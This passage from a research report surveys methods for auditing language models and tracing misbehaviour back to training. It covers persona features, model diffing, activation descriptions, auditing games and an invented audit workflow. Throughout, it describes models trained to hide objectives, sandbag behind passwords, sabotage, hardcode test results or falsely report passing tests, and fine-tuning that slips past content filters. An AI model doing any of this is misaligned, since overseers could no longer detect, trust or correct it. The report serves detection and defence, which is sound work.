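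They also found that the records most harmful to learning tended to have badly wrong advantage estimates. An advantage estimate is the training program's approximation of how much better an action was than the model's usual choice. In these records, the estimate was often positive for a bad action or negative for a good one. The model could therefore learn the wrong thing even when the raw score was correct, so a developer should keep the advantage estimates along with the scores.

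Looking at one round at a time can miss long-term effects. In a simulated moon landing, *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found actions that steadied the lander and helped in the long run but looked harmful when judged over a short period. Its method follows an example's effect through later rounds and separates the optimisation effect, where changed weights carry over into later updates, from the sampling effect, where the changed model produces different rollouts.

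They tested the method on two simulated walking robots by retraining with groups of examples removed. Its predictions correlated with the actual results at 0.19 and 0.22, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for a method that ignores later training. Including the sampling effect made almost no difference. Leaving it out saves computation, but the test covered only two consecutive rounds, which gave the rollouts little time to diverge. A correlation of about 0.2 is also too weak to attribute a behaviour to any one rollout. For now, an auditor of a language model would probably learn more from comparing rewards across thousands of rollouts, as OpenAI did with the goblins.

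## What do a model's weights and activations add?

Auditors can compare rewards once they know which behaviour to count. OpenAI could search its training records for goblins because a researcher had already noticed them. Auditors can sometimes find a lead in a model's internals before anyone notices a behaviour, because training can change the activations while test scores stay the same. The internals can also hold clues about what kind of material a behaviour came from, which helps when the corpus is too large to read.

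The weights are hard to interpret directly. An auditor can subtract the old weights from the new ones, but the result is billions of small numbers without labels, so most methods study activations instead.

### Splitting activations into features

The activations for one token in one layer are a list of thousands of numbers, and a single number in the list seldom means anything by itself. Models seem to represent far more concepts than they have numbers available, so each number contributes to many concepts. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a small network that learns to rebuild the activations $a$ from a large dictionary of directions $d_i$:

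$$a \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant and $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. Training limits how many features can be active at once, so nearly all of the $f_i$ are zero for any one token. Typical autoencoders for open models have 131,000 features or more, of which about 50 to 100 are active at a time.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that nothing in this training requires a feature to make sense to people. Someone has to name each feature afterwards, usually by reading the texts that activate it most or by having a language model read them. A good name should predict where else the feature will be active, but a name can pass that test and still be wrong. For example, if a feature responds to insecure code and all the examples are login pages, "login pages" will look like a good name until the feature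 becomes active on something else.

### Comparing a model before and after training

Model diffing looks for what training changed inside a model. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used it at OpenAI to study why a model that learns from narrow bad advice misbehaves in general. They worked as follows:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o, using part of its pretraining data.
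2. They ran the same 44 prompts through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code, and calculated how much each feature's average activation had risen.
3. They kept the 1,000 features with the largest rises.
4. They steered the model with each of these features, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations while the model writes. They kept the ten features that produced the most misaligned answers without making more than 10% of the answers incoherent.
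5. They read the documents that activated these ten features most strongly.

Steering tests whether the ten directions cause the misbehaviour. Adding any of them in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting them in the misaligned models made such answers rarer. A direction that merely accompanied the misbehaviour should have neither effect. Subtraction is probably the better evidence for an audit, because strongly adding a direction can put a model into a state it would never reach by itself.

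Wang and colleagues named the most powerful feature "toxic persona". It was active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and on prompts that try to get round a model's safety training by giving it a character to play. Several other features concerned sarcasm. The researchers propose that the model learns many characters from its pretraining text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens those who would give it. The misbehaviour would then spread because those characters also do other bad things.

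*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) objects that a direction found in an already misaligned model might only describe the result. It therefore extracts persona directions before any misaligned model exists and compares interventions on them with interventions on matched random directions.

The most useful result for an auditor is that the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, while the misalignment test still gave a score of 0%. The test first detected misalignment at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored 0% on the same test, although it was more deceptive on other tests.

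The features also gave some indication of what the training data was like. Training on obviously bad advice tended to activate features for sarcasm, while training on subtly bad advice tended to activate one for understatement. An auditor without the dataset could use this to narrow the search.

Wang and colleagues admit that this was a fairly easy audit. They already knew about the misbehaviour, a second model could recognise it, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow. When they repeated the ranking using only the fine-tuning data, without the prompts designed to provoke misbehaviour, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100. But someone would have had to read through those 100 features to recognise the worrying ones, and the steering step still needed a test for the behaviour.

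### Finding the features that cause a known behaviour

The features that change most may not be the ones that matter most. In the GPT-4o study, the toxic persona feature had only the tenth-largest rise. None of the nine features above it made the final list, but one ranked 573rd did. The researchers could test only the top 1,000 by steering, so they would have missed any more important feature ranked lower.

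Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, correct this by ranking features according to their estimated effect on the behaviour. Their method also needs only one model, whereas diffing requires an earlier version for comparison. They collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, one bad and one acceptable. For each answer, they estimate how much its loss $L$ would rise if a feature returned to its average level:

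$$\Delta L_i \approx -(g \cdot d_i)\,\big((a - \bar a)\cdot d_i\big)$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations, and $\bar a$ is the average activation over many prompts. The first factor measures how sensitive the answer is to the feature, and the second measures how far the feature is from its usual level. A feature that could cause the behaviour but is at its usual level on this prompt scores zero, and so does a very active feature that doesn't affect the answer. Subtracting the acceptable answer's score from the bad one's removes much of what the two answers have in common.

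They tried this with 35 pairs on a model trained to give inaccurate health information, and with 148 pairs on a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't. In both cases, more of the top 100 features could steer the behaviour than when they ranked features by change in activation. The same feature ranked first both times, and steering with it raised misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%.

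That feature also shows how a label can mislead. The texts that activated it most were long political arguments, so an auditor who read only those texts might have labeled it "politics". But steering with it made the model aggressive and inflammatory, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing named it "provocative".

The formula assumes that the answer's sensitivity to a feature stays the same as the feature returns to its average, much as influence functions assume a constant rate of change as an example is removed from the data. If the feature is already so strong that a small change makes no difference, the estimate will be near zero even though removing the feature completely might change the answer. The method also needs examples of the bad behaviour, so it cannot find a fault that nobody has seen, although diffing can suggest where to look.

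### From features to kinds of text

If a feature drives a behaviour, an auditor can look for the texts that activate it. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) did this for four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on harmful medical, legal or security advice and a second copy on good advice in the same subject, so that comparing the two would exclude changes that come from the subject alone. They then read the labels of the features that had changed most, chose about 30 per model that looked relevant, and used them to steer the model.

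| Model | Features chosen | Features that caused misalignment | Highest misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% |

The harmful fine-tuning itself had raised Gemma 3's rate to at most 35%. Four in five of the chosen features had little effect, so a suggestive label is weak evidence by itself. It is still some evidence, because random features from the same lists had far less effect. In the three smaller models, the chosen features produced average rates of 2.2% to 4.6%, compared with 0.06% to 0.20% for random ones. How much a feature had changed did not predict how well it steered the model, which supports Dupre la Tour and Mossing's objection to ranking by change.

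Vetter and colleagues then ranked one million web documents by how strongly each one activated 23 of the harmful features. The top documents included stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces. The developers of the four models have not disclosed their pretraining data, so the researchers used a public corpus from OLMo 3 as a stand-in. Nobody outside those companies knows whether any of the four models was trained on these documents. The ranking indicates a kind of text that may have shaped the features, but it cannot identify a source.

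Access to the real corpus would solve only part of the problem. Strong activation does not show that a document taught the model anything, because a feature for French would also be highly active on a French page published after the model finished training. Repeating pretraining without the top documents would test this directly, but Vetter and colleagues could not afford to do so.

They also tried the opposite test, fine-tuning models on the documents to see whether this caused misalignment. Human-written documents, tidied up and paired with suitable prompts, did not reliably do so. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. When GPT-4o-mini wrote new question-and-answer pairs inspired by the same documents, Gemma 3's misalignment rate reached 10.4%, with less than 10% incoherence. Pairs inspired by random documents reached 4.0%.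 So the subject matter contributed, but so did either the question-and-answer format or some property of model-written text. An auditor who searched the corpus only for villainous content could miss this second factor.

### Traces that appear on unrelated text

Fine-tuning can leave a mark that is visible even when a model reads something irrelevant. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through models before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

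$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(h^{\text{after}}_{n,j} - h^{\text{before}}_{n,j}\big)$$

Here $h_{n,j}$ is the middle-layer activation at token $j$ of text $n$. They converted the average into words by inserting it into a prompt that makes the model repeat whatever a token represents. They also used the average to steer the fine-tuned model. For a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking, the words were about cooking, and steering made the model respond with recipes when asked for a joke about a physicist. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, the words included "cat" and "kitty".

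The test covered 33 models that researchers had trained to have faults or quirks. Two AI agents tried to identify the general subject of each model's fine-tuning without the training data. The agent with these results and five questions to the model succeeded for 91% of the models. The agent that could only chat with the model succeeded for 39%, even with 50 questions.

Minder and colleagues warn that these traces may be peculiar to test models. When every training example is about the same subject, a model can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. The researchers checked this by replacing the part of the activations along $\bar\delta_j$ with its value in the original model. The fine-tuned models became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two of the three became better at predicting ordinary text, as expected from overfitting.

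The traces faded when the researchers mixed unrelated text into the fine-tuning data. When they used equal amounts of each, no agent's average grade was higher than the mark for recognising the broad subject. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. The method therefore suits an auditor who suspects that a model's last round of training used a narrow dataset. It still worked on such a model when the only earlier version available was from before chat training. It seems much less likely to reveal a fault like the one in OLMo 2, which arose from hundreds of thousands of varied preference pairs.

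### Putting activations into words

Some newer methods have a language model describe the activations directly, without a dictionary of features. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions about another model's activations, which they receive as input. In their example, a model plays a game in which it must hint at the word "tree" without saying it, and the oracle reveals both the aim and the word. However, it is hard to know where an oracle's answer came from. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that activations hold a lot of information about the surrounding text, so an oracle might reconstruct that text and answer from it. An auditor who already has the text would learn nothing new from such an answer.

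Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, have a built-in check. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a short description. A second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards the pair for a close match:

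$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $\hat h$ the reconstruction and $\bar h$ the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The Claude versions reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Anthropic used descriptions of the model's activations while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and in one case they helped trace a behaviour to its training data. Early checkpoints sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one Russian case, the descriptions suggested that the model was treating Russian as the user's first language well before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. These faulty examples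 are good evidence of the cause even if the descriptions were inaccurate. But the behaviour was so specific that searching the data for English prompts with non-English answers might have found the examples without the descriptions.

The descriptions also contain false statements. They may name a particular king when the text mentions only his dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more reliable. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) adds that the rate of false claims does not fall as training continues.

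Šekrst and Geld make the more basic objection that a good reconstruction shows that the description contains enough information to identify the activation, but not that it correctly explains what the activation does. A description that repeated the preceding text could score well without explaining anything. They also object to how Anthropic presented the method to the public. The announcement, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), has the subtitle "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", which could lead a regulator to treat a description as testimony.

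Steering provides a separate check here too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a description suggesting that the model planned to end a couplet with "rabbit". They edited the description to say "mouse", converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. This changed the rhyme about half the time, which shows that the activation affected the rhyme. Steering is less useful for settling disputed descriptions, such as one saying that a model believes it is being tested, because, as Šekrst and Geld point out, a state representing "this prompt looks artificial" would pass the same checks.

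Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the method on a small open model, Qwen3-8B, and got some encouraging results. The model was better at identifying an essay writer's native language from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay. Rewarding true claims briefly at the end of training made the descriptions more accurate, but doing so throughout training made them vague.

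Other results support Šekrst and Geld. With longer training, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less informative about how the model had solved mathematics problems. In another test, the model saw 30 questions with the right answer marked and then one with a wrong answer marked. If the model replied wrongly, the researchers removed the mark and asked again to establish whether it had caused the error. The descriptions had to reveal whether it had, and neither longer training nor the researchers' improvements to the method helped much. Bazzani and Mossing also cite earlier work in which such tools were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. An auditor asking what caused a particular answer should therefore edit the prompt and run the model again where possible.

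### When the search finds nothing

A search that finds no harmful feature does not show that the model is sound, because the dictionary may lack a feature that represents the fault. Diffing with an autoencoder built for the original model can reveal that training strengthened an existing feature, but not that it created a new one. Wang and colleagues suggest that longer training may call for crosscoders, which learn one dictionary from both versions of a model.

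The choice of layer also matters. Bazzani and Mossing's autoencoder was trained on layer 24, but for six models with a secret word, it revealed the word more reliably from earlier layers. Most tools read a single layer, and an auditor cannot know in advance which one will be informative. The choice of prompts matters too, because the features behind a backdoor may never become active if none of the prompts contains its trigger.

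Agreement between studies can be weaker evidence than it looks when they share a tool. Three of the four harmful features that Vetter and colleagues found in Llama had also turned up in an earlier study that selected features differently. But both studies used the same autoencoder, so both would have missed any feature absent from its dictionary. It would be a better check to repeat the search with a second autoencoder, or to plant a similar fault in a copy of the model and see whether the same search finds it.

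### Models built to be traceable

Some developers want to avoid the naming problem by building the concepts into the model. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes the company's own model, Steerling-8B, in which every output passes through a layer of concepts that people can read and adjust. The company says it can trace any passage the model writes to the closest of 11 billion chunks of training text. It also says that adjusting the concepts reduced harmful answers from 80% to 29% of test prompts.

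Both claims come from the company itself. The first is weaker than it sounds, because the tracing finds training text similar in meaning to the model's output but does not measure that text's influence. In one of the company's examples, the model writes that Barack Obama was the 44th US president, and the matched document is about Abraham Lincoln.

The reduction in harmful answers came partly from steering the model towards the response "I cannot help with that", and a model that refused every request would score 0%. Guide Labs says its method did better than fine-tuning on 10,000 corrective examples, but the fine-tuned model was a Llama model, so the two figures come from different models. It describes the results as early and says it has only begun to test how reliable the approach is.

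## Do auditors with deeper access find more planted faults?

In an auditing game, researchers plant a fault in a model to test whether an audit would find it. One team trains the model to misbehave in a particular way, and other people, who know only that something may be wrong, investigate it for a limited time. Because the first team knows what the fault is, it can count the audits that miss it as well as those that find it.

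Deeper access has helped auditors in some of these games and misled them in others. The clearest benefit came in an experiment with AI agents as auditors, where reading the training data worked far better than questioning the model.

### The 2025 auditing game

The best-known game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). Reward models, which score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning, make systematic mistakes. One might, for instance, score long answers too highly. Marks and colleagues planted a fault by training a language model to exploit such mistakes and to conceal that it was doing so. Four human teams then investigated the language model, according to *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025).

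Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) connect this result with access. A team with the weights and the training data found the objective, and the team that could only query the model did not.

This is weak evidence that deeper access helps. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, it would be the query-only team a quarter of the time. Teams also differ in skill. Even if access did decide the outcome, the comparison can't separate the effect of having the weights from that of having the training data. The same people also can't play again, because they now know the answer.

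AI agents can replay the game as often as researchers like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that could chat with the model, use interpretability tools and search the training data by meaning. It found the objective in 13% of runs, and often failed in the others because it had fixed on an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Both the interpretability tools and the data search were key to the agent's success. However, Anthropic had developed the agent on the same game, so these rates may overstate its ability.

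Auditors in such a game may not need the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents written descriptions of a deliberately misaligned model's activations. These agents beat the baselines on an auditing benchmark and could succeed without seeing the data.

### When some of the models are sound

Every model in the 2025 game had a planted fault, so a team could not lose by raising a false alarm. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a harder game at the UK AI Security Institute. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the input contained a password. The other three performed normally, but the team gave them harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

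The auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes to the activations. They classified one model out of five correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three sound models as sandbaggers. They then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and classified two out of five correctly, which is still worse than guessing.

The extra access did produce useful evidence. A probe correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger across many tests, but double negatives triggered false alarms in other models. Training on a single correct answer restored both sandbaggers to full performance. It also improved some models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back.

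The auditors did not know how the models had been trained. Unless the developer had left them out, a training record would have contained the examples with the password, and those examples would have been hard to explain innocently.

Output tests did much better when the models did not try to hide. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's test of a lightweight version of its pre-release audit on five models, three of which its researchers had trained to sabotage the company's work. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations. A human auditor who reviewed the results identified all five models correctly within the two hours allowed.

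The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the sabotage in individual conversations, but averaging over thousands of conversations, many of which showed other kinds of erratic behaviour, hid this evidence. The human auditor found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring conversations, which required no deeper access to the model.

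### AuditBench and the tools that helped

AuditBench can be used to compare tools across many faults. Its 56 models, all based on Llama 3.3 70B, cover 14 hidden behaviours, ranging from flattery to a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. For each behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker method that showed them only suitable answers or a stronger one that also penalised confessions.

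The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the model under test in all 13 set-ups, and in 12 of them it also had an extra tool. The agent made 16 attempts on each model with each set-up. An attempt counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right, which is a fairly generous standard. The table shows some of the results.

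| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with automated prompts | 58.0% |
| User messages written by the model, with automated prompts | 53.2% |
| Opening words that the model must continue, with automated prompts | 51.6% |
| Results from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not need the weights, but an ordinary chat window doesn't offer them. Their success depended on a second model that wrote varied prompts and returned all the results. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same tools did no better than chat alone.

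Tools that read or changed activations helped mainly with the easiest models. On models trained on documents with the weaker concealment method, the agent's average success rate was 46.9% with these tools, compared with 40.2% with chat alone. The tools made little difference on models trained on conversations with the weaker method. With the stronger method, they lowered the agent's success rate by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 on conversation-trained ones. On the hardest group, no tool of any kind beat chat by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which of these groups best resembles a frontier model with a fault.

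One of the successes shows how an auditor can recover part of the training data without access to it. Some models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. When the agent made these models write the user's side of a conversation, they produced users who said they worked for Anthropic, as the users in the training conversations had. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. It found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with weaker concealment. None of the activation tools helped the agent discover this behaviour. An auditor with the training conversations could simply have read them, but AuditBench did not test an agent with that access.

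### Why a good tool may not help

A tool can work well by itself and still fail to help an investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues tested tools alone by having a language model judge whether a tool's output contained enough information to identify the planted behaviour. This was much easier than the investigating agent's task, because the judge could compare the output with the true behaviour, while the agent first had to come up with the right hypothesis.

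For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder revealed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. That clue is obvious to anyone who already knows the fault, but the auditing agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

Tools can also distract an investigator. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the model roughly a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to test ideas from them, such as self-preservation, which agents with chat alone almost never raised. Steering a model towards honesty often made it claim faults it did not have, and the agents followed those false leads.

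In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. More capable agents may make better use of such tools, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap could narrow. But the human auditors in the sandbagging game also had trouble interpreting their probes, so the problem isn't limited to small language models.

### Trading access for queries and computing power

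If a developer refuses access to a model's internals, an auditor might be able to compensate with more queries or more computing power. Goyal, Cen and Ho tested this by varying how much of the model's internals the auditor could read, how many queries the auditor could make, and the size of the probe that the auditor trained to reach a verdict. Probe size stands in for computing power. They use "data" to mean the queries, not training data.

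Let $P(\ell, n, p)$ be the best score that an auditor achieves with access level $\ell$, $n$ queries and a probe of size $p$. All the combinations that give the same score $c$ satisfy

$$P(\ell, n, p) = c$$

and form a level curve, like a line of equal height on a map. Suppose an audit with 100 queries and access to internals scores the same as one with 1,000 queries and outputs only. At that point, 900 extra queries are worth as much as the internals, and this is the exchange rate between them. If no number of queries can bring the output-only audit up to the same score, no exchange is possible.

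| Task | Models tested | What mattered most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | Queries and probe size |
| Detect manipulated responses | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to internals |
| Detect lies | 4 language models | Access to one hidden layer |

The fairness gap was the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. Since it depends only on outputs, more queries give a better estimate. With reasonably large probes, extra queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

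In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer answered a query with the classifier's response to a different input. The researchers measured the auditor's success by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. With only the classifier's final predictions, the auditor scored about 0.5, the same as guessing, regardless of the number of queries. Access to the raw score behind the prediction raised the average AUROC by 0.08, the last hidden layer added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the first hidden layer added another 0.05. An auditor who suspects the developer of cheating has a good reason to ask for access to the model's internals, although these classifiers had only five inputs and were far simpler than a language model.

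For lie detection, access to the hidden layer closest to the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. More queries did not fully replace that first layer. The average AUROC was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, compared with 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. Using 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer gave 0.98.

These high scores were for the kind of lies used to train the probes, lies the researchers had instructed the language models to tell. On other kinds of lies, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and all the transcripts. For one kind, more access made detection slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to detect the instruction to lie. Their level curves are also optimistic, because each point is the best of 64 runs on the test data, and a real auditor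 might get only one attempt.

The study did not vary access to training data, which a forensic audit needs most. Goyal and colleagues leave this for future work, along with access to weights. Their results therefore can't show whether extra queries could make up for missing training data, or whether an auditor would do better to negotiate for that data than for more access to the model's internals.

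### What the training data added

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) did vary access to training data, but in a narrower setting. AI companies let customers fine-tune some models on their own data, which customers can use to weaken a model's safeguards. The researchers prepared eight harmful and five harmless fine-tuned models. All the harmful datasets could pass a content filter that checked one example at a time. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 audited each model 20 times with each combination of tools and gave it a risk score.

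| What the agent could use | AUROC | Harmful models caught at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the model before and after fine-tuning | 0.563 | 1.4% |
| A standard safety test | 0.761 | 19.4% |
| Fine-tuning data | 0.849 | 23.1% |
| Data and questions | 0.788 | 20.3% |
| Data, questions and a safety test adapted to the data | 0.865 | 47.7% |
| The same, plus summaries of the data and a tool for running code | 0.811 | 56.2% |

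Questions alone were nearly useless because many of the models misbehaved only on a particular kind of input. The data often revealed what that input was, so the agent could try it. The rise from 23.1% to 47.7% shows the value of using the data to design a test of the model.

More access did not always improve the result. Access to the data alone gave a higher AUROC than access to the data plus questions, or than the fullest set of tools. Reading the data was much less useful when the harmful examples were rare or when the dataset was a list of numbers from a misaligned teacher model. The false-alarm figures are rough because each set of tools was tested in only 100 audits of harmless models, so a 1% rate allows one mistake.

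This is still the most direct evidence here for giving auditors the training data. But the agent had the exact dataset from a short, final round of training, and could compare the models before and after it. Finding a fault's cause somewhere in pretraining would require a much larger search.

### How well planted faults represent real ones

Researchers call a model with a planted fault a model organism, after the animals biologists use in experiments. They first need to check that the fault is really there. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models against criteria set in advance. A model had to show its stated behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and more often than an ordinary Qwen3-14B model did, with the lower end of the confidence interval for the difference above 20 percentage points.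 Seven of the 13 models passed.

AuditBench found that all its Llama-based models showed the planted behaviours more strongly than the original Llama, but a behaviour can be stronger than in the original and still be rare. If an auditor fails to find a rare behaviour, the weakness of the planted fault may be as much the reason as the auditor's method.

How useful a tool seems may also depend partly on how researchers trained the model organisms they tested it on. *How to train your model organism* (2026) examined models with planted biases in clinical tasks. Among models with a gender bias, one interpretability tool revealed less about the bias in those that had kept more of their original chat quality (correlation −0.40). Among models with a racial bias, the tool revealed more in those that were more accurate on the clinical tasks (correlation 0.49).

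Planted faults may be easier or harder to find than unplanned ones. AuditBench's behaviours came from narrow fine-tuning, which may make them easier to find than faults that emerge gradually from varied data. In the sandbagging game, the opposing team chose and trained its models to defeat the auditors, which may have made them harder to catch than a model that learned to sandbag by accident. But a fault that depends on a password may be easier to remove by training. Results from a game therefore don't directly estimate how many faults an audit of a frontier model would catch.

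Some planted faults resemble faults that arise in real models. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* argues that the 2025 game is realistic because frontier models also learn to exploit mistakes in reward models, which contributes to sycophancy. This resemblance makes the game a better test of whether auditors can recognise such behaviour. It is less useful for testing whether they can find the cause, because the researchers planted the fault deliberately. The OLMo 2 fault with format instructions, by contrast, arose from ordinary preference data.

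These games also test whether auditors can tell what is wrong with a model, or whether anything is wrong at all. A forensic audit has to identify the cause as well. Planted faults could test this because the people who planted them know the cause. Researchers could add harmful data or a faulty reward partway through a full training run, give auditors the corpus, checkpoints and rollouts, and check whether they find the right cause without blaming data that didn't contribute to the fault.

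## How would an audit be run from start to finish?

No developer or outside auditor appears to have published a complete audit of this kind for a frontier model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a workflow for investigating AI incidents, but they call it a first scaffold and have not tried it on a body of real investigations. An audit that traces a behaviour back to training needs a few more steps:

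1. Fix the question and the scope.
2. Preserve the evidence, starting with whatever will disappear soonest.
3. Reconstruct the model's lineage.
4. List the rival explanations and work out what each one predicts.
5. Test the predictions against the data, the training history and the model's internals.
6. Retrain without the suspected cause where possible.
7. Report each finding with a stated degree of confidence.

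The following case, including its figures, is invented to show how the steps of an audit fit together. A company sells a coding model that is supposed to write a program, run its tests, and then send the user a final message. Customers complain that the model sometimes claims the tests passed when it never ran them.

### Fixing the question

The auditor asks what in training made the model claim that tests had passed when it hadn't run any, because "Is the model honest?" is too broad for an audit to answer. A case counts if the model reports passing tests in its final message and the command log contains no test run. The auditor excludes cases where the model misreported a test it did run, because those may have a different cause.

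Before looking at any results, the auditor writes down this definition and sets aside 1,000 new coding tasks for measuring the rate. Otherwise the auditor could easily adjust the definition until a favoured explanation fits.

### Preserving the evidence

Investigators of ordinary computers follow an order of volatility, which means that they collect the most perishable evidence first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun adapt the order in RFC 3227, a guideline on collecting digital evidence, to AI systems:

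| Order | Evidence | What recovery depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Memory of the AI chips, including activations | Recording equipment set up before the incident |
| 2 | The full text the model received, including instructions and retrieved documents | Whether the system saved it |
| 3 | Network traffic and tool calls in progress | Whether anyone was capturing them at the time |
| 4 | Ordinary memory of the machines running the model | Tools that are still immature |
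| 5 | Logs of requests and responses | Whether logging was on |
| 6 | Document stores that the model consults | Copying them before they change |
| 7 | Saved records of an agent's actions and memory | Whether the system kept them |
| 8 | Weights and checkpoints | Access, since they are fairly stable |
| 9 | Training data, pipeline and lineage | Usually the original developer's cooperation |

Most of what a training audit needs is at the bottom of the table, but it can still be lost. A developer may delete old checkpoints to free storage, overwrite a scoring program with a newer version, or shut down the environments where rollouts ran. Staeves and colleagues also warn that someone may have destroyed records deliberately, in which case deletion logs and backup expiry records become evidence.

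In the invented case, the developer automatically deletes rollouts after 30 days. The auditor therefore first asks it to suspend deletion immediately, then starts copying the weights, which can wait because nobody plans to delete them.

The auditor computes a hash of each file on receipt, and the developer digitally signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, which shows who vouched for the file. But neither the hash nor the signature shows that the file was genuine when the auditor received it. If an engineer edited the scoring program the day before the audit, the edited version would pass both checks.

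The chain of custody is a log of every transfer. Each entry records the item, its hash, the time, who handed it over, who received it, and why. The auditor works only on copies. *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies similar rules to a model that investigators use as a forensic tool. A hash identifies the model's exact weights and configuration, and investigators can run it on the evidence in a case but not retrain it. A training audit does involve retraining, so every retrained copy needs its own hash and a record of which checkpoint it came from.

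Even an exact copy of the model may not repeat the original behaviour, because the output can depend on random sampling, the settings, the state of any tools, and which version the provider's software sent the request to. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed behaviour and the exact version and context that produced it. Without that link, an auditor may be examining a different model from the one customers complained about.

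### Rebuilding the lineage

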